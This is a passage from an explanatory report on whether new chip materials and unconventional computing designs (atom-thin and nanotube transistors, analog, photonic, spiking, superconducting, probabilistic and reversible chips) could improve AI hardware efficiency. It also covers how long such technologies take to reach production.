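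WUJI processes a 32-bit number one bit per clock cycle, so at 1 kHz it can do about 31 additions a second. Semiconductor Today (2025) reports that it uses 0.43 milliwatts, which comes to about 14 millionths of a joule per addition. That is 20 million times what an H100 uses per operation. Much of the difference comes from WUJI's design. Its channels are 3 micrometers long, it runs at 4 volts, and it has only n-type transistors, which waste power that a CMOS chip would save.

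The Penn State computer, described in *A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer*, fixes the last of these problems by pairing n-type and p-type transistors, but it can execute only one type of instruction. The MAGIC-1000, a 2026 successor from Nanjing University, Suzhou Laboratory and Huawei, has just over 1,400 transistors, fewer than WUJI. It handles four bits at a time and keeps its working data on the chip. Electronics For You's *2D Chip Opens New Path for Computing* gives its density as 9,336 transistors per square millimeter. An H100 has about 98 million in the same area.

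Yield, the share of parts that work, is a bigger obstacle than speed. In the WUJI project, 99.92% of individual transistors worked, so about one in 1,250 failed. If faults were independent, about 40% of circuits with 1,152 transistors would have no faulty ones, but only 7% of the team's 1,152-transistor registers worked. The researchers blamed the low yield on their cleanroom and unstable tools. For half of all B300-sized chips to be free of faults, no more than about one transistor in 300 billion could fail. Manufacturers can switch off damaged sections, so the real requirement is looser, but it is still far stricter than one failure in 1,250.

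The most important result of 2026 came in June, when the Belgian research center imec, the chipmaker TSMC and the equipment maker ASML presented n-type and p-type two-dimensional transistors on the same 300-millimeter wafer, the size that large factories use. Neighboring gates were 50 nanometers apart, close to the spacing in advanced silicon chips. According to Semiconductor Today (2026), 94% of the transistors worked. So far, researchers have achieved higher yields only with larger transistors.

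Individual transistors look much better than circuits. Evertiq's *Ny studie* (2026) reports that researchers at Chalmers and Stanford shrank single-layer transistors to very small sizes without losing performance. In October 2026 a South Korean team replaced selected selenium atoms in a tungsten diselenide film with oxygen, sulfur or tellurium, which turned parts of the film into an insulator, an n-type semiconductor or a conductor. iNews24 (2026) reports that the resulting transistor needed 61.3 millivolts per tenfold change in current. That is close to the 60-millivolt limit for ordinary transistors, but it also shows that thinness alone doesn't get around that limit.

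Contact resistance is another weakness. Electrons have to cross an energy barrier where a metal wire meets the semiconductor, and in very small transistors this junction can limit the current more than the channel does. Engineers measure the resistance in ohm-micrometers because it falls as the contact gets wider. In 2023 a Nanjing University team reached 42 ohm-micrometers with antimony contacts on molybdenum disulfide, which is low enough for an advanced chip. Contacts to p-type materials usually have several times the resistance. Larger contacts have lower resistance but take up more space, which is why the 50-nanometer spacing was hard to achieve.

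*A Valuable and Low‑Budget Process Scheme of Equivalized 1 nm Technology Node* simulates a chip with transistors made from stacked sheets of molybdenum disulfide. According to the paper's *Correction*, the chip would run 28% faster than its silicon equivalent at the same power. That gain requires both contact resistance below 150 ohm-micrometers and very high electron mobility in the same tiny transistor. Even if engineers achieve this, the 28% gain would be smaller than one year's growth in AI chip performance per dollar.

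In the review *Chips in the Flatland*, Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues (2026), who work in the field, set a standard for two-dimensional transistors to beat silicon. At gate lengths below 10 nanometers, at least 100 or so of these transistors would have to match silicon on three of five measures, including current, contact resistance and consistency. No published result had met that standard when the review appeared in May 2026. The researchers think two-dimensional materials are unlikely to replace silicon in fast processors in the foreseeable future. They see better prospects for very short gates, flexible electronics and extra layers of circuits on top of silicon.

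China Daily's *Shanghai readies launch of innovative 2D chip* (2026) describes a demonstration line for WUJI processors, with full-scale production scheduled for June. WUJI is designed for small connected devices, where low cost and low power consumption matter more than speed.

### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a tube about a nanometer wide. Electrons pass through it with very little scattering, so a nanotube transistor can carry a large current at low voltage. Lower voltage is especially valuable because it also cuts the energy used in the wires, which is proportional to the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage would cut that energy by three-quarters.

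Researchers built nanotube circuits before circuits made from two-dimensional materials, and the largest nanotube circuits have more transistors. Stanford researchers built a computer with 178 nanotube transistors in 2013, and a team at MIT built a processor with more than 14,000 in 2019. It ran a short program that printed a greeting. In 2024 a Peking University group made a small AI chip with 3,000 nanotube transistors, which classified handwritten digits with 88% accuracy while using less than a third of a milliwatt.

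Purity and placement are the main difficulties. About a third of nanotubes normally grow as metals, which conduct all the time and can't act as switches. Chemists can now sort nanotubes so that fewer than one in a million is metallic. But a processor with hundreds of billions of transistors, each with several tubes, would still contain hundreds of thousands of metallic ones. The MIT team reduced the problem by choosing circuit layouts that tolerate some metallic tubes. The tubes must also lie parallel and evenly spaced a few nanometers apart over a whole wafer.

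Nanotubes may be more useful as an additional layer. In December 2025 a group from Stanford, MIT and other universities presented a chip with nanotube transistors and memory built directly above silicon circuits. The chip, made in a commercial American factory, performed about four times as well as a comparable flat chip, and in simulations taller versions did up to 12 times as well on AI tasks. The comparison was with flat chips made by a similar, old manufacturing process, not with an H100, but a fourfold gain is much larger than the 28% from replacing the transistors in a flat design.

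### Oxide transistors and ferroelectric memory

Main memory stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, with a transistor to control access. Some of the charge leaks through the transistor, so the memory has to rewrite each bit about every 64 milliseconds. Transistors made from metal oxides, such as the indium gallium zinc oxide in many display screens, leak far less. In 2020 imec showed that memory cells with two oxide transistors and no capacitor could hold a bit for more than 400 seconds without rewriting.

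Two-dimensional materials offer some of the same advantage. Trakarnvanich and colleagues describe molybdenum disulfide cells that kept their charge for 0.25 seconds with a capacitor and 1.3 seconds without one. They also describe a 6,144-transistor memory block in which stacking the transistors in three layers cut each cell's area by 70%.

Oxide transistors are too slow for a processor's arithmetic, and good p-type versions are scarce. But factories can add them on top of a finished chip at low temperature, and display makers already produce them over large areas. In December 2024, Kioxia and Nanya presented an experimental memory in which oxide transistors control access to each cell.

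Ferroelectric memory uses crystals in which a voltage pulse shifts atoms slightly to one side, where they stay when the power goes off. The direction of the shift stores the bit. In 2011 German researchers reported this behavior in thin films of hafnium oxide, which chip factories already used as an insulator. Older ferroelectric materials stopped working in very thin films and contained elements that factories prefer to keep out.

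Ferroelectrics have reached by far the largest scale of the new materials. In 2023 Micron presented a chip with two layers of ferroelectric memory that held 32 gigabits and ran at close to the speed of ordinary memory. That is 32 billion cells, while the largest processor made from two-dimensional materials has a few thousand transistors. High-bandwidth memory is more demanding, because each stack holds 24 gigabytes or more and must withstand years of constant rewriting.

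Storing data for longer does little for AI by itself, because a busy memory chip uses only a small part of its energy to rewrite data. Moving the bits to the processor takes more energy. Charging a one-centimeter wire with a capacitance of 2 picofarads to 0.7 volts takes about half a picojoule, while a vertical wire 10 micrometers long would take a thousandth of that. Materials that let a factory build memory directly on top of the processor could therefore save much more energy than materials that only improve each memory cell.

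### Wires and heat

Copper wires conduct less well as they get thinner. An electron in copper normally travels about 40 nanometers between collisions, but the narrowest wires on a chip are less than 20 nanometers wide, so electrons keep hitting the sides. Copper also needs a lining to stop its atoms from spreading into the insulation, and the lining takes up room that could carry current. Ruthenium and molybdenum conduct less well than copper in bulk, but they lose less conductivity as wires narrow and can work with little or no lining.

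In 2025 Stanford researchers described niobium phosphide, a material that conducts better as it gets thinner because much of its current flows along the surface. A film 1.5 nanometers thick had about a third of the resistivity of copper at a similar thickness. The film doesn't need to be a perfect crystal, so factories could deposit it at temperatures that don't damage the chip. The team measured only films and had not yet shown that narrow wires made from the material would work as well.

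A metal with lower resistance mainly makes signals faster. The energy needed to charge a wire is ½CV², which doesn't depend on resistance, so halving the resistance leaves the energy per bit unchanged. It can save some energy indirectly, for example because long connections need fewer amplifiers. To cut the charging energy itself, engineers have to lower the voltage, shorten the wire or reduce its capacitance with a different insulator. Ho and colleagues estimated that a better insulator could reduce capacitance by at most about a factor of four compared with silicon dioxide, and the best candidates tend to be brittle. Intel has tried combining a new metal with a better insulator, and in 2024 it reported that ruthenium wires separated by air gaps had up to 25% less capacitance.

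Diamond conducts heat about five times as well as copper and more than ten times as well as silicon. A layer of it can spread heat away from a chip's hottest spots, so the chip can run faster without overheating. Diamond normally grows at temperatures that would ruin a finished chip, but a Stanford group has found a way to grow it at about 400°C. The coating lowered the temperature of gallium nitride radio transistors by about 70°C. AI processors have a different power density, so the coating may not cool them by the same amount.

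A heat spreader hardly changes the energy each calculation uses. It would help most in stacked chips, where heat from the lower layers has to escape through the layers above.

### What one better part does for the whole chip

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up one part of a job, applies to energy too. If a new material makes a part that uses 30% of a chip's energy ten times as efficient, the whole chip does

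1 / (0.70 + 0.30/10) = 1.37

times as much work per joule. Even if the part used no energy at all, the gain would be only 1.43-fold. At one doubling every 2.7 years, ordinary progress delivers a 1.37-fold gain in about 15 months.

The table below applies the same calculation to the rough H100 budget. The last column shows how far each gain would move the training-compute trend if electricity were the only limit.

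| Part made ten times as efficient | Share of energy | Gain for the whole chip | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 21% | 1.24-fold | 1.6 months |
| Reading main memory | 19% | 1.21-fold | 1.4 months |
| Everything else on the chip | 59% | 2.15-fold | 5.7 months |
| All but arithmetic | 79% | 3.4-fold | 9 months |

A better transistor would help with more than the first row, because control circuits are also made of transistors. One that needed less voltage would also save energy in every wire on the chip. But most reported advantages of two-dimensional transistors concern leakage and size. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 measurement in which leakage accounted for less than 2% of a processor's energy, so eliminating it might save very little.

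The time savings are upper limits, because electricity is rarely the only constraint and makes up only a few percent of the cost of training.

New memory materials are more promising when speed is the limit. A chip generating an answer for one user spends nearly all its time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory, so memory that delivered data ten times as fast would make the chip almost ten times as fast. The same memory would help much less in large-scale training, which reuses each weight thousands of times. A breakthrough in memory would therefore speed up running models, especially on long agentic tasks, more than training them.

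Stacking memory on processors is the most promising use for these materials, and it requires several of them at once. The upper transistors have to be made at low temperature, which favors oxides, nanotubes and two-dimensional semiconductors. The memory has to be dense, and the heat has to escape. Chipmakers already stack ordinary silicon. AMD has sold processors with extra memory bonded on top since 2022, and high-bandwidth memory is a stack of silicon chips. New materials could still offer an advantage, because building layers directly on one another allows far more vertical connections than bonding finished chips together. But they would have to outperform stacked silicon, while most laboratory comparisons use flat chips.

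## Chips that compute in other ways

Silicon, nanotube and atom-thin transistors all switch between 0 and 1. Some engineers want to replace or rethink that switching. Their designs compute by adding electric currents, by making beams of light interfere, or with circuits that flip at random with controlled odds. A matrix product that takes a digital chip many thousands of switching steps can then happen almost at once. The rest of the computer still uses digital numbers, though, and converting to and from them can take as much time or energy as the arithmetic.

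### The chip to beat

Developers usually state efficiency in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). One TOPS/W equals one operation per picojoule. These figures are best compared with those of the newest conventional chip, currently Nvidia's Rubin. Nvidia lists 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt data center, or 2,500 watts per chip, including the power used by everything else on the site. At peak speed, Rubin's efficiency is therefore 1.6 TOPS/W with 16-bit numbers, 7 with 8-bit numbers and 14 with 4-bit numbers.

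Like the H100, Rubin falls far short of its peak when it serves a single user. Its memory delivers 19.2 terabytes per second, or about 38 trillion 4-bit weights. Each weight is used in only two operations, so the chip performs 77 trillion operations per second. That is 0.03 TOPS/W at full power, though the chip would draw somewhat less with some circuits idle. Unconventional chips have their best chance in this gap between 0.03 and 14 TOPS/W.

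Designers of digital chips are also working to improve energy efficiency. Nvidia says that a Rubin rack produces up to ten times as many words per megawatt as the GB200 rack it replaces. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's own chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three large models.

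### Multiplying with currents

Analog in-memory computing does arithmetic inside the memory that holds the weights. The memory is a grid of row and column wires with a device at each crossing. Each device's conductance (how easily current flows through it) represents one weight, and the chip applies the inputs as voltages on the rows. The current through a device equals its conductance times the voltage (Ohm's law), and the currents entering a column wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law). Each column's total current therefore represents the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights.

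Suppose that 0.1 volts represents an input of 1, and 10 microsiemens represents a weight of 1. The inputs are 2 and 1. The first column holds the weights 1 and 3, and the second holds 4 and 2. The currents are

first column: 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 microamps

second column: 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 10 microamps.

One microamp represents 1, so the array has produced the correct answers, 5 and 10. A 512-by-512 array would do 262,144 multiplications at once in the same way.

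Real devices are less exact. If the device for 3 has drifted down to 27 microsiemens and the device for 4 was set slightly high, at 42, the currents become 4.7 and 10.4 microamps. An analog-to-digital converter then turns each current into a number. A 4-bit converter with steps of 1 microamp rounds them to 5 and 10, which removes the errors. A 3-bit converter covering the same range has steps of 2 microamps and rounds them to 4 and 10. With hundreds of rows, the small errors can add up to more than one step, and rounding then no longer removes them.

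These errors can ruin a large model's accuracy. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated the language model Phi-4 on an analog array with 6-bit converters, as the array would behave one day after programming. The model's average score on a set of tests fell from 74.4% to 27.0%. They then rearranged the calculation without changing its result, by subtracting the average input, which a digital circuit can handle separately, and mixing the weights so that no single large value used up the array's range. This raised the score to 72.2% without retraining.

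### What conversion costs

Reading a column's output exactly requires a high-resolution analog-to-digital converter. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) describes an example with 256 rows of devices that have 32 levels each. Even if every input is just 0 or 1, the column can produce about 32 × 256 different values, which take 13 bits to distinguish. Once noise limits a converter's resolution, each extra bit roughly quadruples its power consumption.

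Converting analog results to digital can use up the energy that analog computing saves. A 256-row column does 256 multiplications and about as many additions, which would take a digital chip around 77 picojoules at 0.15 picojoules per operation. *SimSkip* (2026) puts one 8-bit conversion at 1.93 picojoules, so if each column needed only one conversion, that step would use about a fortieth of the digital chip's energy. But many designs feed in an 8-bit input one bit at a time and convert the result after each bit. They may also use separate columns for positive and negative weights, and split an 8-bit weight between two devices. A design that does all three needs 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 conversions, or 62 picojoules, which is only a fifth less than the digital figure and excludes the energy of the array itself. One more bit of resolution could raise the conversion energy to about 250 picojoules, three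 times the digital figure.

The array still avoids fetching weights. A digital chip uses about 10,000 picojoules to read 256 8-bit weights from main memory. That is far more than the energy used for conversion if the chip uses the weights for only one word, but if it uses them for 300 words, the reading takes only 34 picojoules per word.

Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025), in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*, report that converters use up to 60% of the energy in leading analog chips. To reduce this, they aligned the converter's steps with whole numbers, the only results a column of 0s and 1s can produce. In a simulated 256-row column, the converter then needed three fewer bits of resolution.

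Low precision also explains some of the highest efficiency claims. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) describes an analog array that reaches 1,023 TOPS/W with 1-bit inputs and outputs, but 8.4 TOPS/W with 7-bit ones. A 4-bit digital laboratory prototype that Nvidia's researchers presented in 2022 also achieved high efficiency, at 95.6 TOPS/W.

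### Analog chips with real models

The most advanced analog chip of 2026 uses flash memory, the kind in phones and memory cards. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) bonded a logic chip from IBM to a stack of Micron flash cells and loaded the combined chip with an image-recognition network of 11 million weights. It sorted small photographs into ten categories with 95.96% accuracy, compared with 96.39% for the same network in software. With a hundred categories, the gap grew to about three percentage points. The chip computed the matrix products, with the rest of the network's calculations done in software.

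The analog chip achieved 4.2 TOPS/W, converters included, with errors equivalent to using 3-bit weights. That is under a third of Rubin's 4-bit peak, and the Rubin figure covers a whole data center, but it is about 140 times what Rubin achieves with one user. By this rough comparison, the analog chip is more efficient unless a Rubin chip can use each weight for around 140 words at a time, as it often can in a busy AI service.

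The chip's main advance is its density of 4.8 million weights per square millimeter, over 70 times that of an earlier IBM chip. At that density, DeepSeek-V3's 685 billion weights would fit on about 170 chips the size of an H100, instead of the more than 12,000 needed at the earlier chip's density. So far, researchers have run only small language models on analog hardware. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* reports an average accuracy 1.8% below the digital reference on seven language tasks. The model had 7.1 million weights, about a hundred-thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

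For larger models, the evidence comes from simulation. In *SMART-AIMC*, Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026) simulated LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on a design that uses precise converters only where the model is most sensitive to error. They estimated 16.93 TOPS/W for the main matrix products, compared with 2.42 for a digital version, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Two of the three work at EnCharge AI, which develops analog chips.

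Chen and colleagues chose the digital version to isolate the effect of analog arithmetic and say it doesn't represent a commercial chip. It uses a 28-nanometer process, which is over a decade old. Attention and some other steps are digital in both versions because they multiply numbers the model has just produced. These steps are 8% of the operations, but by the study's figures they use slightly more energy than all the analog ones. Over a complete layer of the model, the analog design's gain falls from sevenfold to just under fourfold. Its efficiency is then 8.6 TOPS/W, compared with Rubin's 8-bit peak of 7. A newer process would also improve the analog design, although converters tend to gain less from smaller transistors than digital logic does.

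### Why training is harder

Most of these chips are for running trained models. Narayanan and colleagues' chip has to erase a whole block of flash and then set the devices one by one. That is fine for a model that stays in place for months, but training changes every weight at every step, perhaps hundreds of thousands of times. Flash cells wear out after thousands of rewrites. Training also adjusts weights by tiny amounts, most of which would be too small to register in a device with 16 levels.

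Analog chips also offer less benefit for training, because digital chips already reuse each weight many times during training. Analog chips could help indirectly with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts only require running the model. But each change to the weights would require reprogramming the chip, so the benefit would depend heavily on the number of attempts between updates.

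### Arithmetic with light

An optical processor encodes its inputs in beams of light. It splits and recombines the beams in a mesh of small interferometers, which make light waves reinforce or cancel each other by adjustable amounts. With the right settings, the light leaving the mesh represents the product of the inputs and a matrix. The calculation takes as long as light takes to cross the chip, and the mesh itself loses little energy.

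In photonic processors, the laser, detectors and converters use most of the power. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) shows how much reported efficiency depends on which components developers count. The Taichi processor's 160 TOPS/W covers only the optical chip. PACE, a packaged accelerator that multiplies by 64-by-64 matrices, reaches 4.21 TOPS/W without its laser. With the laser included, it reaches 2.38 TOPS/W, a third of Rubin's 8-bit peak.

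Optical networks still run simple test problems, such as recognizing handwritten digits. The hardware in *Scalable native signed optical computing enabled by dual-wavelength incoherent multiplexing* (2026) recognized 91.63% of digits, compared with 92.81% for an ideal electronic version of the same network. Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal (2026), in *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training*, report 94.49% accuracy on the same kind of task and calculate that their design is 220 to 330 times as energy-efficient as a leading graphics chip.

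That comparison has the graphics chip process one image at a time, which leaves nearly all of it idle. Ranjan and colleagues' design draws 10.83 watts for 843 nanoseconds, or 9 microjoules per image. Rubin could do 64 million operations with that energy at its peak 8-bit speed. A small digital network can recognize about 99% of handwritten digits using fewer than a million operations per image.

Supporters reply that optics will do better with larger models. *Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials* (2026) cites modelling in which the energy advantage over electronics grows with the size of the network. The reasoning is sound for conversions, because an N-by-N mesh does N² multiplications but converts only N inputs and N outputs. A 64-by-64 mesh therefore does 32 multiplications per conversion, and a 1,024-by-1,024 mesh would do 512. But light passes through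 more components in a larger mesh, and each adds some loss and error. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, note that most work has concentrated on the optical parts rather than on integrating them with the electronics they need.

### Links made of light

Optical links between chips are a separate, much more mature technology. They carry digital data and do no arithmetic. The receiver only has to distinguish 0s from 1s, so a little noise doesn't corrupt the data.

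Data centers have long used optical cables. Engineers are now moving the parts that turn electrical signals into light from the edge of the equipment into the same package as the chip, so the electrical signals travel a much shorter distance. According to Hashrate Index, Nvidia's Spectrum-6 network switch has these built-in optics and is five times as power-efficient as the previous generation.

The direct savings from optical links are modest. The network between machines accounts for 9–13% of the cost of training, so even if it were free, a developer could buy at most 15% more computing for the same money, or about a month of growth at the trend rate for training compute. Faster links can also reduce the time chips spend waiting for data from each other, which could be a larger benefit. Because optical links are already entering products, much of their benefit is part of the baseline trend.

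### Spiking chips

Spiking chips copy the way neurons communicate. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs over time and sends a brief signal, called a spike, only when the total passes a threshold. Neurons that aren't sending spikes use little energy. Intel's Loihi 2, the best-known example, is built from ordinary digital transistors, but its circuits work only when a signal arrives, and each has its own memory beside it.

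That memory is the main attraction. In 2024, Intel combined 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a system called Hala Point. It draws up to 2,600 watts, about as much as one Rubin chip and its share of the rest of the data center. Together, its chips can read their own memory at 16,000 terabytes per second, over 800 times as fast as Rubin reads its main memory. Hala Point has room for 128 billion connections, so DeepSeek-V3 would need at least six such systems.

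The strongest test with language used a model that avoids matrix multiplication. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) reports that Loihi 2 generated text three times as fast as an H100 running the same model, using at most one-fourteenth of the energy per word fragment. The H100 read prompts faster and was also more efficient when they were long.

The model had only 370 million weights, and most of an H100's capacity goes unused when it runs such a small model for one user. The result is more convincing for robots and phones, which have only one user, than for data centers. Developers would also have to show that models without matrix multiplication can match the best transformers.

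### Superconducting logic

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are very cold. Superconducting chips represent bits as tiny voltage pulses that travel through loops of such metal. Josephson junctions, each made of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them, switch the pulses. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) reports that each switching operation takes energy in the attojoule (10⁻¹⁸ joule) range and that the circuits can run at tens to hundreds of gigahertz.

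They also need cooling to about 4 kelvin. Moving one joule of heat from that temperature to a room at 300 kelvin takes at least 74 joules of work, and large real coolers need several hundred. Each attojoule used on the chip therefore requires several hundred attojoules of electricity for cooling. A transistor in the H100's multiplier uses about 300 attojoules per switch, based on the earlier figures for the chip's arithmetic, so cooling could cancel the whole energy advantage. *Beyond Silicon* concludes that the technology is viable mainly for large computing installations and for special uses such as controlling quantum computers.

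AI data centers are large installations, so this doesn't rule out superconducting chips. But a big model needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory close to the processor, and superconducting memories hold far less. Researchers are still working out which models would suit the hardware. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026), for example, designs the model and hardware together.

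### Chips that use randomness

Generative AI involves a lot of random choice, and a digital chip has to calculate its random numbers. Thermodynamic or probabilistic chips get randomness from electrical noise instead. Their basic unit, the p-bit, keeps flipping between two states. Neighboring p-bits influence how much time it spends in each, and the strength of their influence acts as a weight. Averaging many readings of a p-bit gives a weighted sum of its neighbors passed through a smooth curve, which is what an artificial neuron computes. Precision is hard to increase here too, because each extra bit takes four times as many readings.

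*Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites simulations in which such chips use between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of the energy of graphics chips. The paper's own demonstrations all ran in software. *Online local learning for generative thermodynamic computing* (2026) addresses training, which few of these approaches attempt, but with only three images of handwritten digits. Normal Computing designed a chip called CN101 that uses related physics to solve systems of linear equations and draw random samples. The company hopes to generate video with a successor by early 2028.

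The startup Extropic makes the boldest claim about language models. Its *Z1T* (2026) estimates that a small language model would use 0.29 microjoules per word fragment on a system with Z1 chips, which have about 270,000 p-bits each. An H100 would use 41 microjoules, or 139 times as much, if it ran at 10% of its peak speed, and 4.1 microjoules at full speed. These are projections based on an earlier prototype. A conventional helper chip uses over 95% of the energy counted for the Z1 system, and the estimate leaves out the energy needed to move data between that chip and the Z1.

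They also leave out the model's last layer, which scores every word fragment in the vocabulary and, in this small model, has more than twice as many weights as all the other layers combined. With that layer included, Extropic puts its own system at about 136 microjoules. Adding the layer to the H100's total, at Extropic's own figure for energy per operation, gives roughly 130 microjoules at 10% of peak speed and 13 at full speed. The 139-fold advantage therefore disappears, and Extropic's system at best roughly matches the H100.

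Extropic replies that a graphics chip could run the last layer instead, which would cut the total by about 30% compared with using the graphics chip for everything. The saving would be greater in a larger model, where the last layer is a smaller share of the work. The company also expects up to a thousandfold gain from a future chip that does the helper's work. However, its models have sparse connections to suit the hardware, and it extrapolates that they need about ten times as much training compute to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

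### Recycling the energy of a switch

An ordinary chip turns the ½CV² of energy from each switch into heat. A reversible chip is designed to recover most of it. It raises and lowers its voltages gradually, and a resonant circuit collects the returning charge for the next cycle. Charge can flow back only if the chip can undo each logical step, so the logic must never discard information. *RENESIS* (2026) lists drawbacks including extra wires, leftover outputs and additional steps to reverse the calculation.

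According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), a US government advisory group recommended the idea in 1984, and about a dozen programs have since made test chips. The most notable recent one is Ice River, made by the British startup Vaire. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. At the usual pace of improvement in chip efficiency, a saving of that size takes about 16 months. The chip has not run an AI model. Hannah Earley, one of Vaire's founders, told eeNews Europe that its logic was deliberately simple, with adders and shift registers, and that the second chip would aim for competitive performance.

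Larger savings require lower speeds. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. Each chip then does half as much work per second, so a company needs twice as many chips for the same output, but its power bill is halved. AI suits this arrangement because its computations are easy to divide among many chips. As Quanta Magazine (2025) explains, cooler chips could also sit closer together, which would save space and reduce the time spent moving data.

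For most AI developers, reversible computing is a poor trade at today's prices. Energy is at most 6% of the cost of training a large model, so halving energy use saves at most 3%, while doubling the number of chips doubles one of the largest costs. It becomes attractive if chips get very cheap, or if a developer has plenty of chips but can't get more electricity.

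## How long a new chip technology takes to reach production

Vaire used an ordinary factory process for its reversible chip, which has standard silicon transistors. Chips made of nanotubes or atom-thin sheets need manufacturing processes that no large factory has yet. Developing such a process usually takes much longer than making the first working device.

### From one good transistor to millions of chips

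A laboratory can make a few transistors on a fragment of material about a centimeter across and publish results for the best one, which engineers call a "hero" device. Production requires making that same transistor across the full surface of thousands of 300-millimeter wafers.

The first difficulty is getting the material onto the wafer. According to imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*, growing a two-dimensional semiconductor directly on a wafer normally takes about 1,000°C, which would ruin any circuits already there. Engineers can instead grow the film on a better surface, such as sapphire, and transfer it to the wafer at around 300°C, but the extra steps cost money and can damage the film. In 2024 imec transferred films covering whole wafers with a yield of more than 99.5%. But half a percent of a 300-millimeter wafer is 3.5 square centimeters, and tiny holes adding up to that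 area could spoil every chip on the wafer.

Factories also have strict rules about contamination, because trace impurities can ruin silicon transistors. When chipmakers switched from aluminum to copper wiring in the late 1990s, they had to line every wire to contain the copper and keep the copper equipment separate. Many laboratory recipes for molybdenum disulfide use salt to speed up growth, but the salt's sodium drifts through a transistor's insulation and changes the voltage at which it switches. Nanotubes often carry traces of the metal that catalyzed their growth. Developers have to remove these impurities before a factory will let the wafers into machines it uses for other products.

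Yield depends on the size of the chip as well as the quality of the process. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is

yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. An H100 has an area of about 8.1 square centimeters. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 44% of such chips would be flawless. With one per square centimeter, only about one in 3,400 would be. This is why a process that is good enough for a small sensor can be useless for an AI processor.

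Chip designers need software that predicts how each transistor will behave, and a library of ready-made circuit blocks. The factory can't supply reliable versions of either until its process stops changing. Designing the chip then takes more time. According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, developing a chip can cost over $100 million and take more than two years.

The last steps are more predictable. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2011), a joint plan by the world's chip industry associations, gives typical times. Equipment suppliers have to deliver test versions of new tools two to three years before production. Customers take one to twelve months to approve sample chips. A large factory then needs nine to twelve months to go from 20 wafers a month to 20,000, or from 6,000 chips to 6 million in the roadmap's example. New generations of silicon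 have historically reached 20–30% of the industry's capacity within a year of first production, so most of the delay comes before production starts.

Developers also need software that runs their models on the new chip. In 2024 Intel said its Gaudi AI chips would miss a $500 million sales target, partly because the software was hard to use. The need for new software affects unconventional designs more than new materials. A graphics chip with better transistors could run existing programs, but an analog or spiking chip often needs new ones, even if an existing factory can make it.

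### Six lead times

The table below shows the time from the first published device that used the same basic principle to the first chips sold in quantity. For extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuit patterns with very short-wavelength light, the starting point is a pattern printed in a laboratory.

| Technology | First demonstration | First volume product | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
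| High-k metal gates | 1999, transistors with hafnium or zirconium oxide | 2007, Intel processors | 8 years |
| Gallium nitride transistors | 1993 | About 2005, radio amplifiers | About 12 years |
| Fin-shaped transistors | 1989, Hitachi | 2012, Intel processors | 23 years |
| EUV lithography | 1986, NTT | 2019, Samsung and TSMC phone chips | 33 years |
| Gate-all-around transistors | 1988, Toshiba | 2022, Samsung chips | 34 years |
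| Carbon nanotube transistors | 1998, Delft and IBM | None yet | 28 years so far |

High-k metal gates reached production fastest because the industry urgently needed them and could leave much of the transistor unchanged. The old insulator under the gate had become so thin that current leaked through it. Hafnium oxide has the same electrical effect in a thicker layer, and a metal gate works better with it than the old silicon one. *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) dates this crisis to 1997 and describes how the response was organized through the industry's roadmap and government research programs. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Look Now for Answers in the Next Decade*, the new gates cut leakage more than a hundredfold.

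Gallium nitride also reached the market fairly quickly, but in small chips that handle radio signals and, later, electric power. Customers were willing to pay more for these chips because silicon does those jobs less well. After 33 years, nobody sells a gallium nitride processor that competes with silicon. A material can therefore appear in its first product long before it is used in an AI chip, if it ever is.

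Fin-shaped and gate-all-around transistors were slow to reach production partly because chipmakers didn't need them sooner. Both give the gate better control of the channel, which mattered little while flat transistors were still improving.

Chipmakers wanted extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography before the equipment was ready. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Early machines produced about 10 watts in 2011, and ASML didn't reach the 250 watts needed for fast production until 2017. An Steegen said in imec's *Vision technologies to extend semiconductor scaling* that chipmakers would ideally have had EUV for the 10-nanometer generation, but they got it one generation later.

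Nanotubes still have no mass-produced processor, although a team led by MIT made nanotube transistors in two commercial factories in 2020.

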